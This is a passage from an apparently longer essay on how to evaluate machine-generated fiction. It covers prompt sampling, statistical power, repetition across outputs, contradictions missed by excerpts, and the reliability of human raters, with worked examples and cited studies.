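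On lists of fifteen items, GPT-4 counted correctly 61.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 88.6% of the time when it came after. Replacing the fruit with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy on lists of twenty from 48.2% to 29.6%. Making mangoes more common than peaches reduced accuracy on short lists but raised it on long ones. By the usual formula, 500 trials give a margin of error of at most about four percentage points, so the random choice of lists cannot explain such gaps.

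GPT-4's scores don't show how well current models count, but the statistical problem remains. Each percentage was a good estimate of GPT-4's performance with one wording and one pair of words, but not of its general ability to count. Ball and colleagues conclude that the results varied too much between wordings to give a yes-or-no answer to whether GPT-4 could count. They also warn that experience with people, who can count airedales if they can count mangoes, is an unreliable guide here.

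For generated stories, this means the evaluator has to sample prompts too. With q prompts, k texts per prompt and m raters per text, the variance of the mean is s_P²/q + s_T²/(qk) + s_E²/(qkm), where s_P is the standard deviation of average quality across prompts. Drawing fifty stories from fifty prompts reduces all three terms, whereas drawing them all from one prompt leaves the first at s_P². This is why Appel and colleagues' hundred topics were a better choice than a hundred stories from the creative saleswoman prompt. When two models get the same prompts, some of the variation between prompts cancels out of the comparison, though a prompt may still suit one model better than the other.

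### When the texts were not a random draw

*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) presents the standard statistical remedy for the fallacy, an analysis that includes variation between test items as well as between people. For a study of stories, such an analysis estimates s_T from the differences between the stories' scores and includes it in the standard error. This requires several texts from each source, because a single text gives no information about s_T.

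Calling the texts random does not make them so. Suppose an evaluator asks for ten stories on each of 50 prompts and keeps only the best one for each prompt. With s_T = 0.5, the chosen stories are on average 0.77 points better than the model's usual output. The analysis would report a standard error of about 0.06, but this would describe the average quality of best-of-ten stories, not of the model's usual output. Adding another 50 stories chosen the same way would reduce the standard error but not the 0.77-point bias.

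Wells and Windschitl reply that the analysis does not require random sampling. They regard it as a check on whether a result repeats across different items within one experiment, and add that psychologists rarely sample their participants at random either. Their defense is fair for a limited claim. If human stories beat machine stories in 45 of 50 pairs, the result clearly doesn't depend on one odd pair, even if the evaluator chose all of them by hand. But nobody can extend the result to the model's ordinary output without knowing how the evaluator chose the pairs, and researchers seldom report this. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* describes the selection of test items in psychology as "typically unsystematic, undocumented, and irreproducible".

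In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) goes further and argues that psychologists have been pursuing the wrong goal for sixty years. He thinks they should choose items to make sure that an effect has the cause they think it has, and then look at the result for each item. Five to ten well-chosen items, he argues, can be more than enough. He reanalyzed a study that used twenty pairs of scenarios to test whether people find it more acceptable to reveal a secret misdeed when it was intentional. The average difference was highly significant, but nearly half of the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a pair about a man who had cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that people wanted to get him help rather than punish him.

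His advice suits an evaluator who wants to know why readers prefer one text to another, for instance whether a contradiction spoils a story. For that, ten carefully matched pairs of stories, with and without a contradiction, may be better than hundreds of random stories. It is less suited to questions about a model's usual quality, because those concern the average over unselected outputs. Small effects can also require many more items. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations suggesting that researchers may need more than 100.

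Looking at each item is good practice in either case. An average of 6 out of 10 could come from fifty stories that all scored 6, or from forty that scored 7 and ten that scored 2. The difference matters to anyone who plans to send the texts out unread.

Anyone with access to a language model can draw a random output for a given prompt. This gives evaluators an advantage over psychologists, who cannot draw a random child from all eight-year-olds. Prompts are harder to sample because there is no list of everything people might ask for. The closest substitute is a random sample of real users' requests, which represents only those users.

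### The chance of finding a real difference

A small study can also miss a difference that exists. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, define statistical power as the probability that an experiment will reject the hypothesis of no effect when an effect exists. They analyzed existing papers and datasets in language processing and concluded that studies with too little power were common. Under reasonable assumptions, the most common design for human rating studies was too small to detect small differences between models.

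Suppose one model's stories are truly 0.2 points better than another's, with s_T and s_E as before. An evaluator who takes ten stories from each model and has 75 people rate each story will find a significant difference about 14% of the time. Using fifty stories per model with 15 raters each requires the same number of ratings and raises that chance to 43%. Reaching 80%, a common target for statistical power, takes about 125 stories per model with 15 raters each, or 1,875 ratings per model. With one rater per story, 491 stories and 491 ratings per model would also reach 80%, but the evaluator couldn't measure how much raters agree.

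Low power also distorts significant results. With ten stories per model, the observed difference must exceed about 0.45 points to be significant, which is more than twice the true difference of 0.2. Anyone who publishes only the significant results will therefore exaggerate the gap. Card and colleagues list this exaggeration among the dangers of small experiments.

Measurements on news summaries gave similar results. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) reports that recent human evaluations typically used 50 to 100 articles. For two systems that differed by one or two points on a measure of word overlap, 100 articles gave a statistical power of only about 0.20, and 500 gave about 0.50.

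A finding of "no significant difference" from a small study is weak evidence that two sources are equally good. The range of differences compatible with the data is more informative. Appel and colleagues planned for enough readers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Their 95% interval for the difference in enjoyment between the two sets of stories ran from 0.24 standard deviations in ChatGPT's favor to 0.17 in the students' favor. They could exclude a large difference, but not a small one.

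### Sameness across outputs

Readers can't see repetition across outputs, like the name Elara in one model's biographies, by reading a single text. In 1952 the British computer scientist Christopher Strachey wrote a program that made Manchester University's computer print love letters. It put random words from lists into a few fixed sentence patterns, such as "You are my" followed by an adjective and a noun. Every letter ended with the signature M.U.C., for Manchester University Computer. One letter reads like the work of an ardent and rather odd admirer, but the patterns are obvious after a handful. A search for identical letters would have found none, because the lists allowed far more combinations than anyone could print.

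Modern models have no such templates, but researchers have found repetition in the plots they invent. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the beginning of a very short Franz Kafka story in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark. Any one of these would pass as a sensible, if tame, ending.

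A small random sample is enough to reveal this kind of repetition. At GPT-4's rates, ten continuations would include at least two with "second left" about 99% of the time, and at least two with a bakery about half the time. In an afternoon, a reader can find a plot that the model often repeats, even though ruling out a one-in-a-hundred error takes 299 clean letters.

To measure repetition across whole stories, Xu and colleagues devised a score for how unusual each part of a plot is. They cut a story off at successive points and have a model write many alternative continuations from each. GPT-4 then judges whether each continuation contains the original event or something like it. If a share p_j of the continuations that start after part j contain it, the event's score is the weighted average of −log p_j over all cut-off points before the event, so rare events score high. Repetitions in continuations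 from early cut-off points count more, since they show that the model tends toward that event without much prompting.

On 100 stories, plots by GPT-4 and Llama 3 (both now old models) often reappeared in other attempts by the same model, and even in attempts by the other model. The models rarely reproduced the plots of human-written stories. Xu and colleagues suggest that this explains why studies disagree about machine creativity, since a story can seem original to readers who have not seen many others by the same model. But the comparison with people is uneven, because the score measures how often a model would come up with a human writer's plot, not how often other people would. If 100 people continued the Kafka story, quite a few might also send the man left.

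*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the broader claim that different models also resemble one another. In its best-known example, 25 models each answered the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times, and the answers reportedly formed just two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and also checked the original data. The river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%, less often than the sculptor or the pickpocket. In a set of answers from 43 models that the original researchers shared, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The models did repeat one another, but their answers had one dominant image and many rare ones, not two main clusters.

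The claim was about open-ended writing in general, but it rested on a single prompt, and the choice of that prompt had also favored it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried eleven other topics, including love, food and the Internet, and found that "time", the original topic, gave some of the least varied answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline in *Artificial Hivemind*, which compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. The study measured similarity on a scale where 1 means that two answers point in the same direction in a numerical representation of meaning. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with truly different ideas still scored above 0.8, the level that was supposed to indicate convergence. Pairs in the original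 study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Changing the prompt also reliably made the answers more varied, so a measurement of sameness applies to a model together with its prompt.

Neither team collected metaphors from people. The river is an old image for time, and many human writers would presumably choose it too, though perhaps not 80% of them. Giving the same prompt to a few hundred people would provide a comparison.

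## What readers miss when they see only an excerpt

Drawing hundreds of outputs at random doesn't help an evaluator judge global coherence if readers see only a page of each. A page is usually enough to judge fluency, though. If one sentence in ten is awkward and the awkward ones are scattered at random, a 500-word excerpt of about 25 sentences has a 93% chance of containing at least one, and readers can recognize it without seeing the rest of the text.

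A sentence in an excerpt may contradict text outside it. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) defines a continuity error, the most general kind of plot hole, in terms of the propositions that are true in a story. One of them is a continuity error if the rest imply that it is false. In the letter to Miriam, the sentence about the new rent is an error only because of two earlier sentences about the roof. A fuller version of the definition adds the reader's own beliefs to the story's propositions, because stories rarely state common knowledge, such as the fact that the dead don't answer letters.

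### The chance of seeing both halves

Suppose a text of L words contains two conflicting statements d words apart, both well away from the ends. An excerpt of w words can start at about L − w places. It includes both statements only if it starts before the first and ends after the second, which leaves w − d starting places. The chance that a random excerpt shows both is therefore (w − d)/(L − w), or zero if d is at least w. For a 10,000-word story, this gives:

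| Length of excerpt (w) | d = 100 | d = 300 | d = 600 | d = 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 4% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 words | 10% | 8% | 4% | 0 |
| 3,000 words | 41% | 39% | 34% | 7% |

Readers can miss the connection between two distant statements even when they see many excerpts. Ten random 500-word excerpts from a 10,000-word story add up to half its length, but if two related statements are more than 500 words apart, the excerpts will include both only about 16% of the time. Even then, the reader has to connect sentences from two separate passages.

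Some faults are omissions that only someone who has read to the end can detect, such as a mystery that a story introduces and never mentions again. An excerpt can also make a sound story look faulty by leaving out a necessary event. A model's summary had this effect in one of Ahuja and colleagues' examples. In the story, a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. The summary left out the waking, so the dragon seemed to chase the prince while still asleep.

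Even a reader who sees two conflicting statements side by side may not be able to tell whether they are an error. Ahuja and colleagues tested a program that compared a story's sentences two at a time, without the rest of the story. It correctly judged whether a story contained an error 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many pairs that seem to conflict in isolation are consistent in context, for example because a character is bluffing.

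### How far apart contradictions are

How useful an excerpt is depends on d, and *Lost in Stories* has data on it. Li and colleagues had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, turn stories from seven public collections into four kinds of prompts. Each prompt supplied only a minimal plot, an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect.

The same model searched each resulting story for five categories of error: timeline and plot, characterization, world-building, factual detail, and narrative style. It then compared suspicious passages in pairs. For every contradiction, it had to quote the text, give its position, and explain the conflict. In one story, Dorian has blue eyes in paragraph 6, but he and his twin have matching emerald eyes in paragraph 17. In another, a narrator has hitchhiked for a decade but later puts the time at about six years.

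The table shows results for some of the models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken.

| Model | Average length (words) | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Grok 4 | 2,765 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
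| MiniMax-M1-80k | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.45 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-4o's stories were about a seventh as long. Someone who read a few complete stories from each would probably find them equally consistent. To give credit for length, Li and colleagues also ranked the models on each prompt by the story's word count divided by one plus its number of errors. Oddly, an 8,000-word story with one error gets the same score as a flawless 4,000-word story.

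The number of errors correlated much more strongly with length for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (0.97) than for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.48). The error rate per 10,000 words is less predictable in small samples. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same benchmark at target lengths of 3,000 and 6,000 words. From the shorter to the longer length, the rate rose from 0.47 to 1.20 for Qwen3-32B and fell from 0.32 to 0.08 for GPT-5-mini. Each figure comes from only twenty stories, and GPT-5-mini's apparent improvement works out to two errors in the shorter stories and one in the longer stories.

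All these rates are probably too low. Wan and Chen point out that the benchmark's code counts subtypes of error in each story, so five wrong dates of the same kind count once. When they counted every contradiction, the rate for GPT-5.6 Luna writing in a single call rose from 5.4 to 8.0 per 10,000 words. A model judge also misses more errors as the text gets longer. The measured error rate for an early version of their writing system fell by roughly 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words and again between 50,000 and 100,000. They attribute these drops to the judge rather than to better writing.

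One solution is to have the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words. This gives it less text to search for errors while still letting it check that text against everything earlier. By this measure, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, when working from a running summary, made about 29% more errors per 10,000 words in 100,000-word stories than in 10,000-word ones.

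Li and colleagues also recorded where each contradiction occurred in the story, and published the positions for seven subtypes, including conflicts over dates, names, quantities and geography. For six of the seven, the original fact appeared 20% to 24% of the way through the story on average, and the contradiction appeared at 34% to 49%. The average gap was between 23% and 31% of the story. In a 10,000-word story, that is at least 2,300 words, so a 500-word excerpt could not include both the fact and the contradiction in a typical case. The opening pages are an especially poor choice of excerpt because they come before most of the contradictions.

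The seventh subtype, confused narrative perspective, had an average gap of only 4.7%. A slip from "she" to "I" often shows up within a page. But errors of narrative and style had almost no correlation with the other four categories, so readers can learn little from such slips in an excerpt about whether the whole story gets its dates and names right.

The positions are averages over errors that one model found, so they may partly reflect where in a text that model is best at detecting errors. They also vary between the models that wrote the texts. GPT-5's contradictions about dates appeared on average 91% of the way through, though it made so few errors that this could be chance.

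### Studies that shorten what they test

Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023), in *The Next Chapter*, compared human stories with stories by GPT-3, which is much older than today's models. One set of human stories came from an online writing forum, and raters saw only the first ten sentences of each because the researchers had cut them while preparing data to train other models. On a five-point scale, these human stories scored 4.22 for coherence and GPT-3's scored 4.67. The gap was widest for relevance to the prompt, where the human stories scored 3.05 and GPT-3's scored 4.28, perhaps because a person may take more than ten sentences to reach the main idea.

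Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the cutting left some stories without a proper conclusion and lowered their scores. On another set, made up of complete five-sentence stories, the human stories scored slightly higher than GPT-3's for coherence (4.58 against 4.43), although the difference was not statistically significant. The two sets differ in other ways, so the cutting may not explain the whole reversal. Still, the longer test favored GPT-3, both because the human stories lost their endings and because GPT-3 had to stay consistent for only about 120 words.

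Other tests use complete but very short texts. In August 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories on his blog and asked readers to rate each one and guess whether a person or a machine had written it. The stories were about 350 words long, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories over one by my favorite*. ChatGPT wrote four, and the other four were by Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, who have sold around 15 million books between them.

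Lawrence's *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (2025) reports a test in which readers voted on whether each of eight stories was written by a human or a machine. The majority was right about three stories and wrong about three, and the vote on the other two was too close to call. The machine's stories had the higher average rating, and one of them came first. Lawrence does not present the test as rigorous. It had thousands of votes but only four stories from each side, and he notes that the authors normally write long series of novels.

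Lawrence also predicted that with eight 20,000-word novellas, the humans would win every time. He couldn't test this because he couldn't find enough readers, or authors with the time. His results cover only 350-word stories, so the claim about novellas is an experienced writer's guess.

Some indirect evidence supports his guess. In 20,000-word stories that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with a structured record of the plot, Wan and Chen's judge found 7.7 contradictions per 10,000 words, or about fifteen per novella. But they didn't run any human novellas through the same judge. Ahuja and colleagues compared human and machine writing, though with short tales and older models. Their checker flagged an error in 14% of the human-written originals and in 27% to 53% of the models' modern retellings. Even if machine novellas contain more contradictions, readers would have to notice and mind them for his guess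 to be right.

One reader commented on Lawrence's blog that story 7 had seemed human until a bad continuity error, and ChatGPT had written that story. Another reader thought a machine had written story 2, partly because of continuity problems, but its author was a person.

Researchers sometimes have a model judge the whole text while people read only part of it. In *From Personas to Plot*, Ho, Aluru and colleagues (2026) had two models list the faults in stories of up to 60,000 words. The researchers then checked a sample of 320 reported faults, reading the relevant part of the story for each, and agreed with the models on 268. This check is reasonable evidence that most of the reported faults were genuine, but it gives no estimate of how many the models missed, because finding those would have meant reading the rest of the stories.

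### What it costs to read everything

At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word story takes forty minutes to read and a 500-word excerpt takes two. In an earlier example, detecting a small difference between two models required 491 stories from each, with one rater per story. Reading them in full would take about 330 hours per model, compared with 16 for excerpts. At $15 to $20 an hour, the full readings would cost roughly $5,000 to $6,500 per model.

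In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers that hourly rate to judge summaries. They also surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more. Of these, 73% included no human evaluation of the long summaries, and twenty papers described the time or expense as a problem.

One way to reduce the cost is to have people read the whole output but not the source. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 summarize 100 recent books by two methods. Four experienced proofreaders read the summaries without the books, marked every confusing passage and wrote a question about each. In one summary, a man named Proctor "marries his brother Malcolm to Cynthia", who is Proctor's mother, and a proofreader asked how a mother and son could marry.

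Marking each summary took about half an hour and cost $15, for a total of about $3,000. The readers marked 1,193 problems, which Chang and colleagues sorted into eight types. The most common were omissions, such as a person or event mentioned without enough explanation. When the readers checked one another's marks, they accepted about 80%. Nobody compared the summaries with the books, so a summary could do well while getting the plot wrong.

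Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested in *FABLES* whether such summaries were accurate, which requires knowing the book. They considered it infeasible to pay people to read whole books for this, so they hired fourteen people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. GPT-4 split the summaries into separate claims, and each reader checked five summaries of a book with its full text at hand.

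In a study by Kim and colleagues, readers checked 3,158 claims about 26 books. Each book took about eleven hours, and readers were paid $200 per book, or $5,200 in total. Half of the false claims that the researchers analyzed could be refuted only by indirect reasoning, and some readers said that the proper evidence for a claim about style would be the entire book. The method relies on people who have already read the book, and a newly generated novel has no such readers.

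Krishna and colleagues split each summary into units of about a clause, and raters decided whether the source supported each unit. The summary's score was the share of supported units. For summaries of science fiction stories, the average spread between raters was 6.8 points out of 100, compared with 18.5 when they gave one score to the whole summary. Judging a random half of the units produced nearly the same ranking of summaries as judging all of them, although raters' scores varied 30% to 40% more.

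Sampling works here because raters can check each unit against the source separately. But a contradiction within a text involves two or more units, and a random half of the units contains only about a quarter of the pairs and about an eighth of the sets of three, like the one behind the broken promise about Miriam's rent. Krishna and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to coherence. Sampling also did not free raters from reading the source, since nearly all who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the whole document first, even when software highlighted the relevant sentences.

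### How many errors careful readers find

Readers can miss a contradiction even when they read every word. Researchers measure this by planting errors in stories and counting how many of them readers find.

Ahuja and colleagues had models divide human-written stories into three acts, choose a fact from the first act of each, and rewrite the story with that fact reversed. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, so that the later part contradicted the beginning. At least three people reviewed each result that got through an automatic filter, and about 70% of the planted errors passed this review.

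Nine undergraduate English majors read 50 tales from the final collection, in which half the tales had a planted error and the average length was 731 words. They correctly judged whether a tale had an error 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of their mistakes came from overlooking details, even though the tales take about three minutes to read and the students knew exactly what they were looking for. The best models of the time did as well as the students on these tales but barely better than guessing on tales of 1,200 to 4,000 words.

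Li and colleagues report a far worse result for people. They had a model write 200 stories containing a total of 1,000 planted errors, then asked two professional web novelists to read every story in full and record the errors. The novelists found an average of 13.9% according to the results table, or 17.1% according to the accompanying text. The automatic checker found 55%. The novelists did best on inconsistent characters (24%) and worst on factual errors (7%), which models often make.

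But these figures probably do not measure careful reading. The novelists finished all 200 stories within two days and earned a dollar per story. If the stories were about 5,400 words long, as that model's usually were on the benchmark, each novelist would have needed about 72 hours at 250 words a minute. Either the stories were much shorter or the novelists skimmed. About a third of the errors they reported had not been planted, though some of those may have been real mistakes by the model.

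Attentive readers of long stories probably catch contradictions at a rate between those found in the two studies. At either rate, "I read it all and found nothing wrong" is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a reader catches one contradiction in seven, a story in which they find one contains about seven on average.

### When skimming is realistic

If professional novelists miss most contradictions even when paid to find them, evaluators could reasonably ask whether contradictions matter. Many ordinary readers also skim or stop early. Lawrence counted about 3,000 votes on the source of his first story but only 1,129 on the rating of his last, although all eight stories total fewer than 3,000 words. Evaluators could argue that an excerpt shows raters roughly what the audience will see, and that by reading the whole text they would hold a model to a standard its readers don't apply.

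This argument works well for text that people glance at, such as advertising copy, a product description, or the free sample people read before deciding whether to buy a novel. The excerpt should then be the part readers see, which is usually the opening, rather than a random passage from the middle.

Judging by samples doesn't work for text that people act on. Suppose Miriam gets a letter containing a promise not to raise her rent and, further down, a rent increase for June. If she skims the letter and stops at the promise, she will still owe the higher rent in June. Skimming makes the contradiction more harmful because she has no reason to write back and ask about it.

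The argument is also weak for a text with many readers, even if most of them are careless. If only one reader in fifty notices that a murder victim turns up at the wedding, about 100 of a novel's 5,000 readers will notice, and they can tell the others. Ahuja and colleagues mention Reddit forums devoted to plot holes and movie mistakes, and IMDb has a goofs section for each film.

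## How people rate generated text and how far they agree

An evaluator has to turn readers' impressions of randomly drawn texts into numbers. In a typical rating study, the evaluator chooses which qualities to measure, writes a question about each, and gives raters either a scale or a pair of texts to choose between. The evaluator also recruits the raters, decides how many will read each text, checks how far they agree, and combines their answers into one figure.

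### One name, fifteen meanings

Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined 165 papers from the main conferences on text generation between 2000 and 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single quality, and used 204 different names for these qualities. When the researchers regrouped the evaluations by what each study seemed to have measured, they found 71 distinct qualities.

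Studies used "fluency" for fifteen different qualities or combinations of qualities, including grammar, readability and how human a text seemed. One study used it for a mixture of coherence, human likeness and overall quality. "Coherence" had eight meanings, including one combination of fluency and grammar. One study's fluency score can therefore measure roughly the same thing as another's coherence score.

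Most papers give readers no way to notice this. Howcroft and colleagues found no definition of the quality being rated for 279 of the 478 evaluations, and no wording of the question raters were asked for 311. They often had to infer what a study had measured. When nine of them separately coded ten test papers, they agreed on which qualities the papers had measured only slightly more than expected by chance. They revised their instructions before the final coding, but the count of fifteen is still approximate.

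Fifty of the questions that the papers printed asked about two or more qualities at once, along the lines of "how grammatical and readable is this text?" Such a question has no right score for a legal notice that is grammatically perfect but that nobody can follow. If one rater gives it a 5 for grammar and another gives it a 2 for readability, the evaluator will record a disagreement about fluency.

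A clear question can still measure only part of the quality it is meant to measure. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) measured coherence by asking raters "How well do the sentences in the story fragment fit together?" Most people would take that as a question about neighbouring sentences, so it mainly measures local coherence. The landlord's letter to Miriam would score well on this question.

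### A score or a choice

In the 2020 survey, 207 of the 478 evaluations had raters score texts one at a time, and 72 had them compare texts. Karpinska and colleagues surveyed 45 later papers that had hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge stories, puns and other open-ended text. Five-point scales (24 papers) and rankings (23) were about equally common in these papers. Nineteen of the 24 papers with five-point scales labelled only the two ends, so workers had to decide for themselves what the scores in between meant.

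More recent practice is just as mixed. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that 26% of the papers they reviewed from 2024 and 2025 used yes-or-no judgments, 22% used a choice between two texts, 22% used Likert scales and 21% used other numeric scales.

Scores indicate how good the texts are, since an average of 4.5 suggests that they are good and an average of 2 suggests that they are not. But scores also depend on how strict the raters are and what else they have been reading. Asking raters to choose between two texts avoids this problem, because a strict rater and a lenient one can both prefer the same text. The choice doesn't show how good either text is, though, so a model that wins 70% of its comparisons with a very bad model may still be bad.

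Comparisons also take a lot of time. Ten models make 45 pairs for every prompt, and a rater has to read both texts in each pair. Choosing between two 10,000-word stories therefore takes about eighty minutes. By the end of the second story, the rater has probably forgotten most of the details of the first and may well choose by style.

### Agreement beyond chance

Inter-rater agreement is how far raters give the same text the same score, beyond what chance would produce. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

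α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, the average disagreement between two ratings of the same text. D_e is the expected disagreement, the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole study. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree, about 0 if they agree no more than random ratings would, and negative if they agree less than that.

Suppose two raters label ten letters as coherent or incoherent. They agree that five are coherent and three are incoherent, and they disagree on the other two. The observed disagreement is 2/10, or 0.2. Of the twenty ratings, twelve are "coherent" and eight are "incoherent", so two ratings drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 12 × 8/(20 × 19), or 0.505. Alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.505, which is 0.60.

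On a five-point scale, the evaluator can define disagreement as the squared difference between two scores. Scores of 5 and 4 then count as a disagreement of 1, and scores of 5 and 1 as a disagreement of 16, so small differences count much less than large ones.

The first row of the table is the example above. The other rows show what happens when nearly every letter is good.

| Letters | Both "coherent" | Both "incoherent" | Split | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
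|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.505 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.189 | −0.06 |
| 100 | 98 | 0 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.020 | −0.005 |
| 100 | 98 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.66 |

The raters match on 80% of letters in each of the first two rows, but alpha is 0.60 in the first and just below zero in the second. In the third row they match on 98% of letters, and alpha is still about zero. When nearly all ratings are the same, random ratings would also match nearly all the time, so a high match rate alone does not produce a high alpha. Alpha also becomes very sensitive to single ratings. The third and fourth rows differ by only one rating, in which one rater also flags a letter that the other had flagged.

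The alpha of zero in the third row is correct, because the ratings don't distinguish one letter from another. But alpha can't show whether the raters were careless or the letters were all equally good. An evaluator can find out by including a few letters with planted errors, which attentive raters will mark down. Reporting the share of exact matches and the distribution of scores next to alpha takes little extra work and makes a case like this easy to recognize.

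### The ceiling on fluency

This situation is common when people rate the fluency of text from current models. In *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation*, Habibzadeh, Khoshtab and colleagues (2026) had models write children's stories that illustrate Persian proverbs. Three graduate students rated 80 stories, 40 written by people and 40 by GPT-4.1, on five-point scales. Their agreement was 0.88 on how faithfully a story conveyed the proverb's meaning, 0.83 on creativity, 0.82 on overall quality and 0.76 on suitability for children, but only 0.48 on fluency.

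Habibzadeh and colleagues attribute the low agreement to modern models rarely making obvious grammatical errors, which leaves raters with few errors to count and makes their fluency scores depend on which style they like. This is plausible, but the researchers do not separate it from a second effect that could produce the same number. If every story deserves a 4 or a 5, agreement will be low even among raters who share one standard, as in the table above. The human stories probably had few errors too, since they were published texts and the researchers had tidied their punctuation with a language model.

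These figures are intraclass correlations, specifically ICC(3,k), and are not comparable with alphas. They estimate the reliability of the three raters' average score and ignore any constant difference in strictness between raters. An average of three scores is more reliable than one person's score. If the average has reliability R, the reliability of a single rater is R/(3 − 2R), which gives 0.71 for faithfulness to the proverb and 0.24 for fluency.

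Raters agreed much more about creativity than about fluency, even though creativity sounds more like a matter of taste. Agreement depends heavily on how much the texts differ, and the models' stories were less creative than the human ones, so raters had a real difference to notice.

In the study by Karpinska and colleagues, three English teachers rated stories written by GPT-2. They gave the stories an average of 4.56 out of 5 for grammar, close to the maximum, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.00. Their alpha for relevance to the prompt was 0.54, because GPT-2 went off topic in some stories but not in others.

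### Two hundred stories on Mechanical Turk

That study is also the most thorough test of cheap online rating in story generation. The researchers drew 200 prompts at random from a collection of stories on a Reddit writing forum. They paired each prompt with a human story and one by a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on such stories, and cut both to at most 150 words. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability, at $0.20 a story.

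The researchers ran the same task with the same human stories on three weekdays, starting at the same time each day and using new workers each time. All the workers came from English-speaking countries, had completed at least 1,000 approved tasks and had an approval rate above 90%. A fourth group with the same qualifications rated GPT-2's stories, and a fifth saw the human story and GPT-2's story for each prompt together and scored both. The table gives the average scores, along with those of the teachers.

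| Raters | Stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, day 1 | Human | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Workers, day 2 | Human | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Workers, day 3 | Human | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Workers | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, side by side | Human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, side by side | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
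| Teachers | Human | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

An evaluator who collected scores for the human stories only on day 2 would have concluded that GPT-2 wrote about as coherently as people. On day 3 the two would have seemed equally relevant to their prompts, and on day 1 GPT-2 would have seemed slightly more likable. The human stories were identical on all three days, so only the workers can account for the changes. They agreed poorly on coherence, with alphas of 0.14, −0.03 and 0.13.

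Many workers did not read the stories properly. At 250 words a minute, a story of about 135 words takes 32 seconds to read, not counting the time needed to answer the four questions. Karpinska and colleagues used a lenient cutoff, removing every worker whose median time per story was under 40 seconds. This eliminated 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. On day 2, it raised the average coherence rating of the human stories from 3.92 to 4.33, an increase larger than the original gap between the human and GPT-2 stories.

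Amazon's own timing overstates how long workers spend on each task, because they open several at once and the clock runs on all of them. By that timing, one worker spent an average of 360 seconds on each story, but the median interval between the worker's submissions was 13 seconds. Of the 45 papers in the survey, only the 2020 paper on STORIUM, a dataset and evaluation platform for writing stories together with a machine, reported how long workers really took. Stricter entry requirements hardly helped. Even among workers with a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks, the time limit removed 35% of the ratings. People who post tasks seldom reject any work, so nearly everyone has a high approval rate.

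Showing the two stories side by side worked much better. Human scores stayed in about the same range, but GPT-2's relevance fell from 3.44 to 2.70 and its coherence from 3.82 to 3.39. Only the grammar scores were still about the same for both, which is probably correct, since the teachers found no difference there either. The researchers suspect that workers who see only GPT-2's stories get used to them and mark more generously.

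### What the teachers added

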